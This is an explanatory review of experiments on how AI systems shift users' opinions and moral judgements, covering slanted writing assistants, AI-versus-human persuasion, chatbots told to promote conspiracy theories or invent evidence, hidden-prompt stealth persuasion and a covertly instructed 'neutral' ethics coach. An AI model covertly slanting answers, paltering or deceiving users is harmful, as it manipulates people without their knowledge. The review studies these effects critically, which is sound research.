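*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on hidden slant in a writing assistant. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to contribute at least five sentences to a mock Reddit discussion of whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of these people, a hidden prompt told the model to explain why social media is good, and for the other half, why it is bad. The researchers had to repeat the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to go along with whatever the writer had already argued.

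People who used the assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the side it favoured as people who wrote alone. Convenience accounted for some of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished quickly. But the effect was still 0.34 SD among those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

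Participants' opinions shifted as well as their writing. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who wrote with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Few people noticed the slant. Of those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% considered its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

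Jakesch and colleagues could not tell why opinions shifted. The people who wrote alone saw no suggestions, so those who used the assistant may have come across arguments that were new to them. The researchers also asked people about their original opinions only at the end, when the assistant could already have influenced their answers.

A follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), dealt with both problems in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments in detail. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had an assistant that favoured it, and others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing alone. The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point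 on a five-point scale compared with no help. It also moved them more than the list did, so new information cannot be the whole explanation.

Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. These people chose to reject the suggestions, so they may differ from the control group in other ways. Still, the result suggests that reading a suggestion can be enough to shift someone's opinion, even if they reject it.

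In the other experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions and, weeks later, wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who had a slanted assistant moved towards its side, while those without one did not move. The researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others about it straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. The researchers measured only short-term effects.

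Williams-Ceci suggests several ways a slanted assistant might change opinions. People may infer their opinions from what they have just written, adjust their opinions to match it, or find that the assistant's arguments come to mind more easily. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) studied how people use such assistants, drawing on interviews with 19 writers and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading and judging suggestions took up much of the effort people would otherwise have put into thinking of ideas and wording them. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

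People may rarely use that control. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a study of 1,501 British adults who gave their views on political proposals. AI models turned each person's rating, notes or draft into a paragraph, and the researchers asked the person to edit it until it reflected their opinion. People changed the paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their changes were very small. Some were presumably satisfied with it, and paid participants have little reason to word it carefully.

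An assistant's bias does not always carry over to the writer. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) reviews mixed findings on gender stereotypes. Baumler and Daumé III found that stories remained stereotyped even when the model's single-word suggestions went against the stereotype. Such short suggestions may not be enough to change what someone was already going to write. A German study found no gender bias in students' work, but the assistant they used had no measurable bias to pass on.

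Evidence also conflicts on whether noticing a slant protects people from it. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested chatbots with an undisclosed aim of changing people's views on military spending. Recognising the bias did not make people less susceptible, although knowing more about AI reduced their susceptibility slightly. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased. Perhaps people are warier of a political opponent than of bias in general.

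### How strong open argument is

Chatbots that argue openly for a position have larger effects than these writing assistants. The best recent measurement comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers analysed 18,978 typed conversations in which people or AI models tried to persuade members of the British public. In most of them, participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes without being told whether their partner was human, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

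The researchers gave the human experts incentives and help to do well. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. They could win prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did compared with the AI. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written at any point.

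| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to come from speed and length. A debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error under two points either way. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims closely predicted how persuasive a group was.

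Claims could persuade without being true. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think that the partner had lied.

The effects extended beyond ratings to donations. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But among people surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on policy opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

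The contest favoured the AI in some respects, since it took place entirely in typed text between strangers and the humans could not paste in prepared material. A trusted friend or a speaker in the same room might do better. The result about speed and length matters most for hidden influence, because an AI that persuades by saying a lot would find this harder if it had to slip its case into an answer about something else.

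### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

A chatbot can argue openly for a conclusion while hiding that its operator told it to mislead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model then argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to the researchers' fact-check.

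In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 0–100 scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. However, the model moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

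People did not see the misleading chatbot as more biased than the honest one. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger and its tone as less adversarial, perhaps because it was agreeing with something they already half believed. When Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and excluded conversations in which the model had not followed instructions, the chatbot that argued against the theories had slightly higher ratings. The evidence that people rated the misleading chatbot favourably is therefore weaker than the evidence that it changed their beliefs.

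When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell sharply to 4.55 points, while its effect against them remained about 11 points. The fall occurred partly because, in about 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory and often argued against it, which lowered belief. In the rest, it argued for the theory but was only about two-thirds as persuasive as before.

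This may seem to conflict with the earlier British finding that telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive about politics. The likely explanation is that most policy questions have plenty of true facts on both sides, so a model loses little by sticking to them. A false conspiracy theory has far fewer true facts in its favour.

Even so, some influence remained under the accuracy instruction. Across the first three experiments, conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the theories by 5 to 12 points. A model can stress suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put two true statements side by side so that they imply something false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. Fact-checkers who examine each claim separately would miss this kind of slant, which the office worker's chatbot also used.

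The last experiment compared four of the most advanced models at the time and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and lowered belief by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a capable model that resists such instructions, but most had not yet done so.

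These results reveal little about how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because for ethical reasons the researchers had a chatbot correct them straight away. In the first experiment, the correction left people believing the theory about 6 points less than at the start. The misleading chatbots had much less effect on what people said they would post on social media than on what they believed. All the participants began undecided, so committed believers and sceptics might have reacted differently.

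### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the task and made sure that the topic came up. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for an opening. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and recruited people to use a chatbot platform that worked much like ChatGPT. Participants could bring over their preferences from another chatbot, and they used the new one for four weeks before the experiment began. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for eight weeks:

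- The stealth group (1,422 people) had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.
- The control group (1,106 people) had the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The overt group (632 people) also had the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of basic income.

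The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is relevant to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. The chatbot's hidden instruction was to add one or two sentences where they fit naturally, at most once per conversation. Participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked. At the end, 81% of them answered three questions about basic income.

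| Outcome, compared with people who had no persuasion | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, as if in a referendum | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Rating of the chatbot as biased | 0.12 SD higher | 1.28 SD higher |
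| Rating of the chatbot as trying to persuade | 0.13 SD higher | 1.55 SD higher |

The stealth effect is so small that the experiment could only just detect it. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from zero to 0.069 SD. The researchers had predicted the direction of the effect in advance and used a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in that direction and makes a small one easier to confirm. The one-point shift in the imaginary referendum could well be due to chance.

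Only 60% of the stealth group ever had a conversation in which basic income came up. After five weeks the figure was a third, so for all three groups the researchers added an economic news story and suggested some economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching 60% without these additions would have taken 11 more weeks. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, even though the subject is far easier to bring up than abortion or immigration.

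### Correcting for people the message never reached

The figure of 0.034 SD averages over everyone in the stealth group, including people whom the chatbot never tried to persuade. To estimate the effect on those it did reach, Velez and colleagues divided by the difference the hidden instruction made to exposure. It raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued the assigned side by 51 percentage points. This figure is lower than 60% because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing the assigned side. The calculation is:

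0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

It assumes that the hidden instruction could change opinions only through those conversations, which seems reasonable.

The stealth effect on the whole group was roughly ten times smaller than the 0.36 SD effect of the overt conversation. Reaching only 51% of people accounts for a factor of about two, and the weaker effect on those people accounts for the remaining factor of five. So the sceptics' point that politics seldom comes up explains only part of the result.

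One likely reason for the weaker effect is that the stealth chatbot argued less. In a typical stealth conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. This fits the finding that AI persuades mainly through the quantity of its claims. However, more stealth conversations did not clearly produce more persuasion. Participants' earlier conversations were used to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third with the most expected openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more. This is a weak test of repetition, because even the group with more persuasive conversations averaged fewer than two per person.

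The stealth effect may also have been smaller because it had more time to fade. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, whereas a stealth conversation could have taken place weeks before the survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey, the corrected stealth effect was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. These people may differ from the rest in other ways, and the researchers did this analysis only after seeing the results. Still, the tenfold difference probably exaggerates how much more lasting influence an overt conversation has. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later that could have checked this, but they cancelled it because the first stealth effect was so small.

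### Was the persuasion hidden?

The stealth group rated the chatbot as more biased and more inclined to persuade than the control group did. The average differences were about 0.12 and 0.13 points on five-point scales. They may reflect strong suspicion among a few people or slight suspicion among many, so they don't show that most people noticed the slant. The ratings also don't show whether anyone worked out which topic the chatbot was pushing.

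The overt conversation moved opinions about ten times as much as stealth persuasion did, and raised ratings of bias about ten times as much. Relative to its effect on opinions, the stealth chatbot was therefore no better hidden. This comparison is rough, because one group rated a single conversation and the other rated a service it had used for three months, but it supports the argument that an operator who wants more influence has to accept more suspicion.

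In the writing-assistant experiments, by contrast, most people considered heavily slanted suggestions balanced. The researchers asked different questions, but the difference in tasks could also matter. A writing assistant offers an opinion on the subject the person is already writing about, whereas the stealth chatbot had to bring basic income into conversations about something else. Grok's slant was noticed because it did this more blatantly.

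### What the field experiment may overstate and understate

The experiment probably made stealth persuasion easier than it would be in ordinary life. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election. They also paid people to keep talking to the chatbot and encouraged conversations about economics halfway through.

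Other features of the study made opinions harder to change. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and changed only the system prompt. A company willing to take more risks could have its chatbot argue at greater length, and could also train the model to persuade. Participants knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive messages. They had used the platform for only a month beforehand, while some people have relied on the same chatbot for years. The chatbot also always argued against the user's existing view, and an operator might find it easier to harden opinions that people already hold or to sway those who have none.

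The study covered only one issue, so it is also hard to say how far the result would apply to others. Results differed even between the two sides of this issue. The chatbot worked in arguments for basic income more easily than arguments against it, and opponents it tried to persuade moved by 0.057 SD, compared with 0.022 SD for supporters.

The experiment also tested only one kind of slant, raising a topic the user had not mentioned. The side experiment on social media tested another. During the first month, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, the hidden instruction described earlier slanted the answers towards social media's benefits for mental health. For others, a different instruction kept the answers balanced. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 SD, about five times the stealth effect on basic income. This is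 close to the 0.19 to 0.22 SD that Jakesch and colleagues had found with their writing assistant, on a similar question and with a much weaker model. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and had almost disappeared by the final survey, nine weeks after the slanted answers stopped.

The researchers had not registered this side experiment in advance, and they had paid people to raise the topic. But it resembles the office worker's situation more closely than the main experiment does, because the worker asks a question and receives a slanted answer. The slant lasted about a week, and its effect faded after the slant ended. No experiment has measured what would happen if a company kept up such a slant for years on a subject its users regularly ask about.

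## Can conversations with AI change moral judgements?

Most of the experiments described so far tried to shift opinions about policies, products or facts. Judgements of right and wrong may be harder to shift. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects reasons to think so. People's moral principles are tied to their wider outlook on life, and they tend to suspect that anyone who argues against those principles has an agenda. Many moral judgements also start from a feeling, which arguments may not change.

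Chatbots face a further problem because people think machines feel nothing and often distrust their advice. *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four studies in which 2,604 participants were more averse to moral advice from AI than from humans. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with the AI in future more than they would with a human adviser.

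However, the same coldness could make a chatbot more persuasive. If people resist moral arguments partly because they suspect the speaker's motives, they may listen more openly to a chatbot that seems to have none. This could happen even when an operator has given the chatbot a motive through its system prompt.

### Advice on single dilemmas

Distrust of AI advisers does not seem to stop people from following them. For *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people in Britain six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it could sell for $300 online. Participants read advice either to keep the promise or to take the money. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a human with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants then used a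 100-point slider to mark what the person should do. Those who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish. The supposed author made no clear difference to their answers, although participants rated the human as more reliable.

In a second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, consulted a chatbot called AdviceAI on other problems, and then read its advice on the dilemma. For half of them, the researchers made the chatbot give useless answers to the other problems. When one participant asked about teammates who did too little work, it recommended daily interpretive dance and potted plants. People rated this version as much worse, but its advice on the dilemma shifted their answers about as much as the better version's did. Answers changed by 18.5 points on average, though this figure includes changes that would have happened without the advice. Landes and colleagues chose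 the study's two dilemmas because advice on them had shifted answers in the first study, so the effect on everyday dilemmas in general is probably smaller.

Strong feelings may not stop people from changing a moral judgement either. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan about two dilemmas involving a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the switch dilemma, pulling a lever diverts it towards one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge, which most people find more upsetting. Everyone then read arguments from ChatGPT against their answer. About 37% reversed their judgement on the footbridge dilemma and 32% on the switch dilemma.

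People who had been unsure of their answer or found the question difficult were more likely to reverse their answer, whereas general trust in AI did not predict reversals. Older people with lower scores on cognitive tests were especially likely to reverse their answer to the footbridge dilemma. But the study had no group that answered twice without reading any arguments, so some of these people might have changed their minds anyway. Moving a single step on the six-point scale could also count as a reversal.

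### Separating rules from consequences

Someone who comes to accept pushing the man may have begun to care more about saving lives, or to mind less about causing harm. Process dissociation is a method for telling these changes apart. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, explain it with a dilemma that has two versions. In the first, a driver can avoid a mother and child only by swerving into an old woman. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, favours swerving, while deontology, which judges acts by rules such as not harming people, forbids it. In the second version, a group of children stands in the old woman's place, so both approaches condemn swerving. Psychologists call the first version incongruent and the second congruent.

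The method assumes that consequences decide a person's answer with probability *U*, and that the person otherwise rejects the harm with probability *D*. If *C* is the share of congruent dilemmas in which they reject the harm, and *I* is the share of incongruent ones, then:

*C* = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

*I* = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Solving these for the two inclinations gives:

*U* = *C* − *I*

*D* = *I* / (1 − *U*)

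Suppose a person answers ten congruent and ten incongruent dilemmas, and rejects the harm in eight of the congruent ones and five of the incongruent ones. Then *U* is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and *D* is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. After talking to a chatbot, the person rejects the harm in one more dilemma of each kind. *U* is still 0.3, but *D* has risen to 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86, so the person has become more averse to causing harm without caring less about consequences. If the person had rejected the harm in one more incongruent dilemma but no more congruent ones, *U* would have fallen to 0.2 and *D* would have risen only to 0.75.

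A high *D* may reflect a gut aversion to harm as well as belief in a principle, so people who score high are not necessarily followers of Kant. The scores are also unreliable for individuals, partly because the formulas give very different dilemmas equal weight. Group averages are more reliable.

### Chatbots that argue from one moral theory

Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation to test two chatbots built on GPT-4o, one that argued from rules and one that argued from consequences. In their first study, 124 people answered 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and answered again. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again. Each person had about 49 exchanges with the chatbot, or two or three per dilemma. The table shows average scores, which can be negative because the researchers rescaled them.

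| Chatbot and score | Before | After the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based: *D* | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based: *U* | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequence-based: *D* | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequence-based: *U* | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. After the discussions, the rule-based group was 0.90 SD higher on *D*, and the consequence-based group was 0.98 SD higher on *U*. Two weeks later, the first gap had shrunk by about two-fifths, to 0.53 SD, and the second by about a quarter, to 0.73 SD, although Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight.

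The gaps are differences between two groups that chatbots had pushed in different directions, so they cannot be compared directly with the smaller 0.36 SD effect of an overt conversation about basic income. This study had no group without a chatbot, but the second study did. Compared with no chatbot, the rule-based chatbot in the second study raised *D* by 0.77 SD and lowered *U* by 0.75 SD, and the consequence-based one raised *U* by 0.67 SD. The rule-based chatbot had not clearly lowered *U* in the first study.

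Lyu and colleagues take the lasting effect as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so people may have remembered the answers they had reached with the chatbot. New dilemmas would have been a better test of whether people had adopted a principle.

After the dilemmas in the second study, 274 Americans also rated 11 proposed new policies, on issues including abortion rights, gun restrictions, compulsory vaccination and the death penalty. The researchers used mediation analysis, which combines a chatbot's effect on an inclination with the relationship between that inclination and support for a policy. By raising *D*, the rule-based chatbot appeared to reduce agreement with 10 of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11, by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The consequence-based chatbot had no such effect through *U*,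 perhaps because people who care about consequences still disagree about what a policy's consequences would be.

This is weaker evidence than the effect on moral inclinations because the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots, but not to levels of *D*. People with a high *D* may be more religious, for example, which could by itself make them less supportive of abortion or assisted dying. Religion less obviously explains their lower support for gun restrictions. Lyu and colleagues suggest that rule-minded people avoid endorsing anything that might make them responsible for harm, and therefore prefer the status quo. Asking about the repeal of existing policies would have tested this, but all 11 proposals were for new ones.

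### A chatbot with a hidden target

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could covertly change people's moral judgements. In Hong Kong, 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, rated eight events from 1 (not immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one event, a manager promoted a relative despite her poor performance. After rating each event, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again. For four events, they discussed the event with a supposedly neutral ethics coach that had secret instructions to shift their ratings. For the other four, they talked to a control chatbot about neutral topics, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

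The ethics coach argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for severity if it was below 5, and for a randomly chosen side if it was exactly 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for severity, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. The control average hardly changed. Teng and colleagues write that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings were small enough to be due to chance.

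A more serious problem is that the lasting effect could be regression to the mean. Suppose someone's rating of an event varies between 6 and 8 from day to day. If they first rate it 8, their next rating will probably be lower, whatever a chatbot says. Because the ethics coach always argued for a move towards the middle of the scale, regression would look just like persuasion. The control group's average stayed steady, but that does not rule this out, because high ratings that drift down and low ratings that drift up can cancel out.

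Teng and colleagues address the problem by splitting the control events into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Ratings in neither group changed significantly in the minutes between the first and second rating, but ratings of the events that people discussed with the ethics coach did. The immediate effect therefore passes this check, though for leniency the difference from the controls was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

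To test whether the effect lasted two weeks, Teng and colleagues compared the second rating with the third. The high control ratings had fallen significantly, as expected from regression to the mean, while the ratings that the ethics coach had lowered stayed about the same. They conclude that the persuasion lasted. But if the control ratings fell far enough to match the earlier drop in the coached group, the chatbot's effect would have disappeared. Ruling this out requires comparing the total change from first to third rating in both groups, a comparison the paper does not report.

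The paper's overall index of persuasion has a similar flaw. For events discussed with the ethics coach, any move in the direction the coach argued for scores as positive, whereas for control events, rises score as positive and falls as negative. Regression to the mean therefore raises the index for the coached events but largely cancels out for the control events. The index was still higher for the coached events after two weeks, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.043), and regression may account for some of it.

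A conversation about pets is also a weak comparison, because someone who thinks about the manager for five minutes may moderate an extreme rating without any persuasion. A chatbot that discussed the same events without taking a side would have shown how much the slant contributed.

The claim that participants were unaware of the influence is based on their similar ratings of how likeable and convincing the two chatbots were. Those ratings do not measure awareness, since a person can notice that a chatbot is influencing them and still like it. When the eight-week study of stealth persuasion asked participants directly about bias and persuasion, they were slightly more suspicious of the slanted chatbot. The Hong Kong experiment shows that five minutes of slanted conversation can shift moral ratings immediately, but it is much weaker evidence that the shift lasts or that people don't notice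 the influence.

The ethics coach also had little effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers. Teng and colleagues point out that its instructions mentioned only immorality. Still, if people had really come to see an act as less wrong, they might also want a milder punishment.

### Choosing the question instead of the answer

Deng, Wang and colleagues claim in the 2026 conference paper *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?* that AI models can manipulate moral choices without any conversation. They collected yes-or-no answers to everyday dilemmas from 200 people and trained a small language model to predict each person's answers. For pairs of people, they then picked dilemmas on which the two people's models disagreed. The two people gave different answers to 43% of these dilemmas, compared with 37% of those picked by a model without this training. When their answers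 differed, they did so in the predicted direction 77% of the time, compared with 48% for the model without this training.

The method worked even though the models predicted an individual's choice correctly only 63.4% of the time. However, nobody in the experiment tried to change anyone's mind. In the same way, a dinner host who knows that two guests disagree about hunting can start an argument by mentioning it, without changing what either of them thinks. A platform that selected moral questions in this way could make people seem more divided than they are, which would be a form of viewpoint control, but the experiment does not show that it would change their moral judgements.

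### Moral learning and moral manipulation

A change of moral judgement is not in itself harmful, and people often ask friends about hard choices because they hope to understand them better. Landes and colleagues distinguish weighing an adviser's reasons for oneself from deferring, which means believing something because the adviser said it. It is sensible to defer to a physicist about states of matter, but it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend says so. Many philosophers think that moral deference stunts a person's understanding.

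In their third study, AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to 663 people, giving plausible reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. One absurd reason was that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. Plausible reasons were no more persuasive than none. Advice without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, while absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. Akbulut and colleagues rightly cite the study as evidence that people do not adopt AI advice blindly, but the participants seem to have checked only whether the advice was obvious nonsense.

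Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), in *Justification optional*, found something similar with 1,269 people and the footbridge dilemma. An earlier version, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), reports that 70% of people thought it right to push the man when ChatGPT argued for it, compared with 27% when it argued against. Leaving out the argument made no detectable difference, and neither did attributing the advice to a human.

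These results suggest deference but do not prove it. The reason to sell a laptop for $300 instead of $200 is obvious, and the advice without reasons mentioned both prices, so the recommendation may have prompted people to think of the reason themselves.

Someone who asks for a verdict and accepts it has taken a shortcut, but has not necessarily been manipulated. Deference becomes manipulation if the adviser exploits the shortcut, for example by posing as neutral while pursuing a target, as the ethics coach in Hong Kong did. The coach also chose its side according to the participant's rating, so it could tell one person that promoting the relative was worse than they thought and another that it was less bad. It was therefore not choosing its arguments to show people how wrong the manager was, and on Klenk's account this kind of carelessness is what makes influence manipulative. But it was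 instructed to raise genuine considerations, such as foreseeable harm and the pressures on the wrongdoer, so some participants may still have learned something from it.

Lyu and colleagues' chatbots are harder to classify. Each argued from a respectable moral theory, as a philosophy lecturer might, and participants could argue back. However, a lecturer's students usually know there are other theories and which one the lecturer prefers. A user who takes a chatbot's theory for common sense has less chance to question it.

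Researchers could test whether a person learned from a chatbot or was manipulated by asking them to explain their new moral judgement and apply the reason to an unfamiliar case. They could also tell the person about the chatbot's instructions, present the best opposing arguments, and see whether the person still holds the judgement. How long the change lasts is less informative, because people can hold on to a judgement for years after someone has manipulated them into it.

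### From invented dilemmas to people's own

In these studies, people judged situations that researchers had chosen, and none of them had to act on their answers. People may be harder to sway about their own lives. But they often ask for advice because they are unsure, and in Tamura and colleagues' study, unsure participants were the most likely to reverse their judgement.

The researchers also had the chatbots argue for one side, whereas an ordinary assistant might set out several considerations or simply agree with the user. The results are better evidence of what an operator could do on purpose than of how everyday chatbots affect their users' moral judgements. The results may also understate what an operator could do now, because most of the experiments used GPT-4o or models of similar age, which are well behind today's best.

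These findings suggest that if the office worker's employer had told the chatbot to discourage reports, simply recommending that the worker keep quiet might work about as well as arguing for it carefully. The slant would then be harder to prove, because there would be no bad argument to point to. But none of these experiments tested advice on a decision like the worker's, which involves judging a real colleague, perhaps after weeks of thought.

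## Do systems that learn from people's reactions condition them?

The chatbots in the moral experiments followed researchers' instructions and did not adjust their arguments to earlier participants' reactions. Many commercial systems, however, record what people click on, watch or approve of, and adjust their output to get more clicks, views or approval. In the office worker's case, the chatbot learned from repeated visits to praise loyalty, and this praise may have conditioned the worker to keep returning.

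### Operant conditioning and unpredictable rewards

Operant conditioning is learning from the consequences of one's own behaviour. The psychologist B. F. Skinner began studying it in the 1930s by putting rats in a box with a lever. When pressing the lever produced food, the rats pressed it more often. People can learn the same way. Someone may check their phone more often because checking has been rewarding, while still thinking it a waste of time.

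The timing of rewards matters as well as their number. Animals that get food after every tenth press tend to pause after each meal. If the number of presses varies around an average of ten, they press quickly and steadily. They also keep going longer when the food stops, probably because they are used to runs of unrewarded presses. Slot machines pay out on a schedule like this, and a social media feed resembles one, since most posts are dull and an occasional one is delightful. But the resemblance alone doesn't show that feeds have the same effect.

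Conditioning is not always objectionable. A bakery with good bread rewards its customers for coming back, and they do. Conditioning threatens autonomy when a person's behaviour stops responding to their reasons. If the bread gets worse, most customers will go elsewhere, whereas a gambler may keep playing long after deciding to stop. To show that a system conditions people in an objectionable way, researchers would need evidence that the system controls a reward, that the reward changes how people act, and that people would not endorse the change or cannot easily reverse it.

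### Likes and moral outrage

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) examined whether likes and shares teach people to express outrage. The researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When a user's outraged tweets received twice the usual feedback, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. The analysis controlled for how much the user tweeted, how many followers they had, and how much feedback their other tweets received.

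The effect is small, although it could add up over many days and users. It was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. It was also weaker among people with ideologically extreme networks, who expressed more outrage to begin with and could see from their feeds that it was normal.

Observational data cannot rule out other explanations. For example, a scandal that lasts two days could raise both likes and outrage, although Brady and colleagues found similar results when they accounted for events on particular days. They also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes each choice earned. When outrage earned more likes, they gradually chose it more often. But the researchers had paid them to collect likes, so they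 were partly doing what they were paid to do.

In the second experiment, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those, so likes can encourage calm as well as outrage. A platform's ranking algorithm affects how many people see each post, and therefore how many likes it can get. A platform that promotes engaging posts may thus reward outrage without anyone having planned it. Brady and colleagues make this argument but did not test a ranking algorithm. They also measured what people wrote, which may differ from how angry those people felt.

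In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) studied posting in general by adapting a model of how laboratory rats adjust how fast they press a lever for food. Likes take the place of food, and the model predicts how long a person waits before posting again. They compared seven models using data from 2,696 Twitter users. The best ones combined reward learning, in which people post sooner when recent posts have earned more likes, with habit, in which people keep to their usual pace however many likes they get. The most frequent posters showed more signs of habit.

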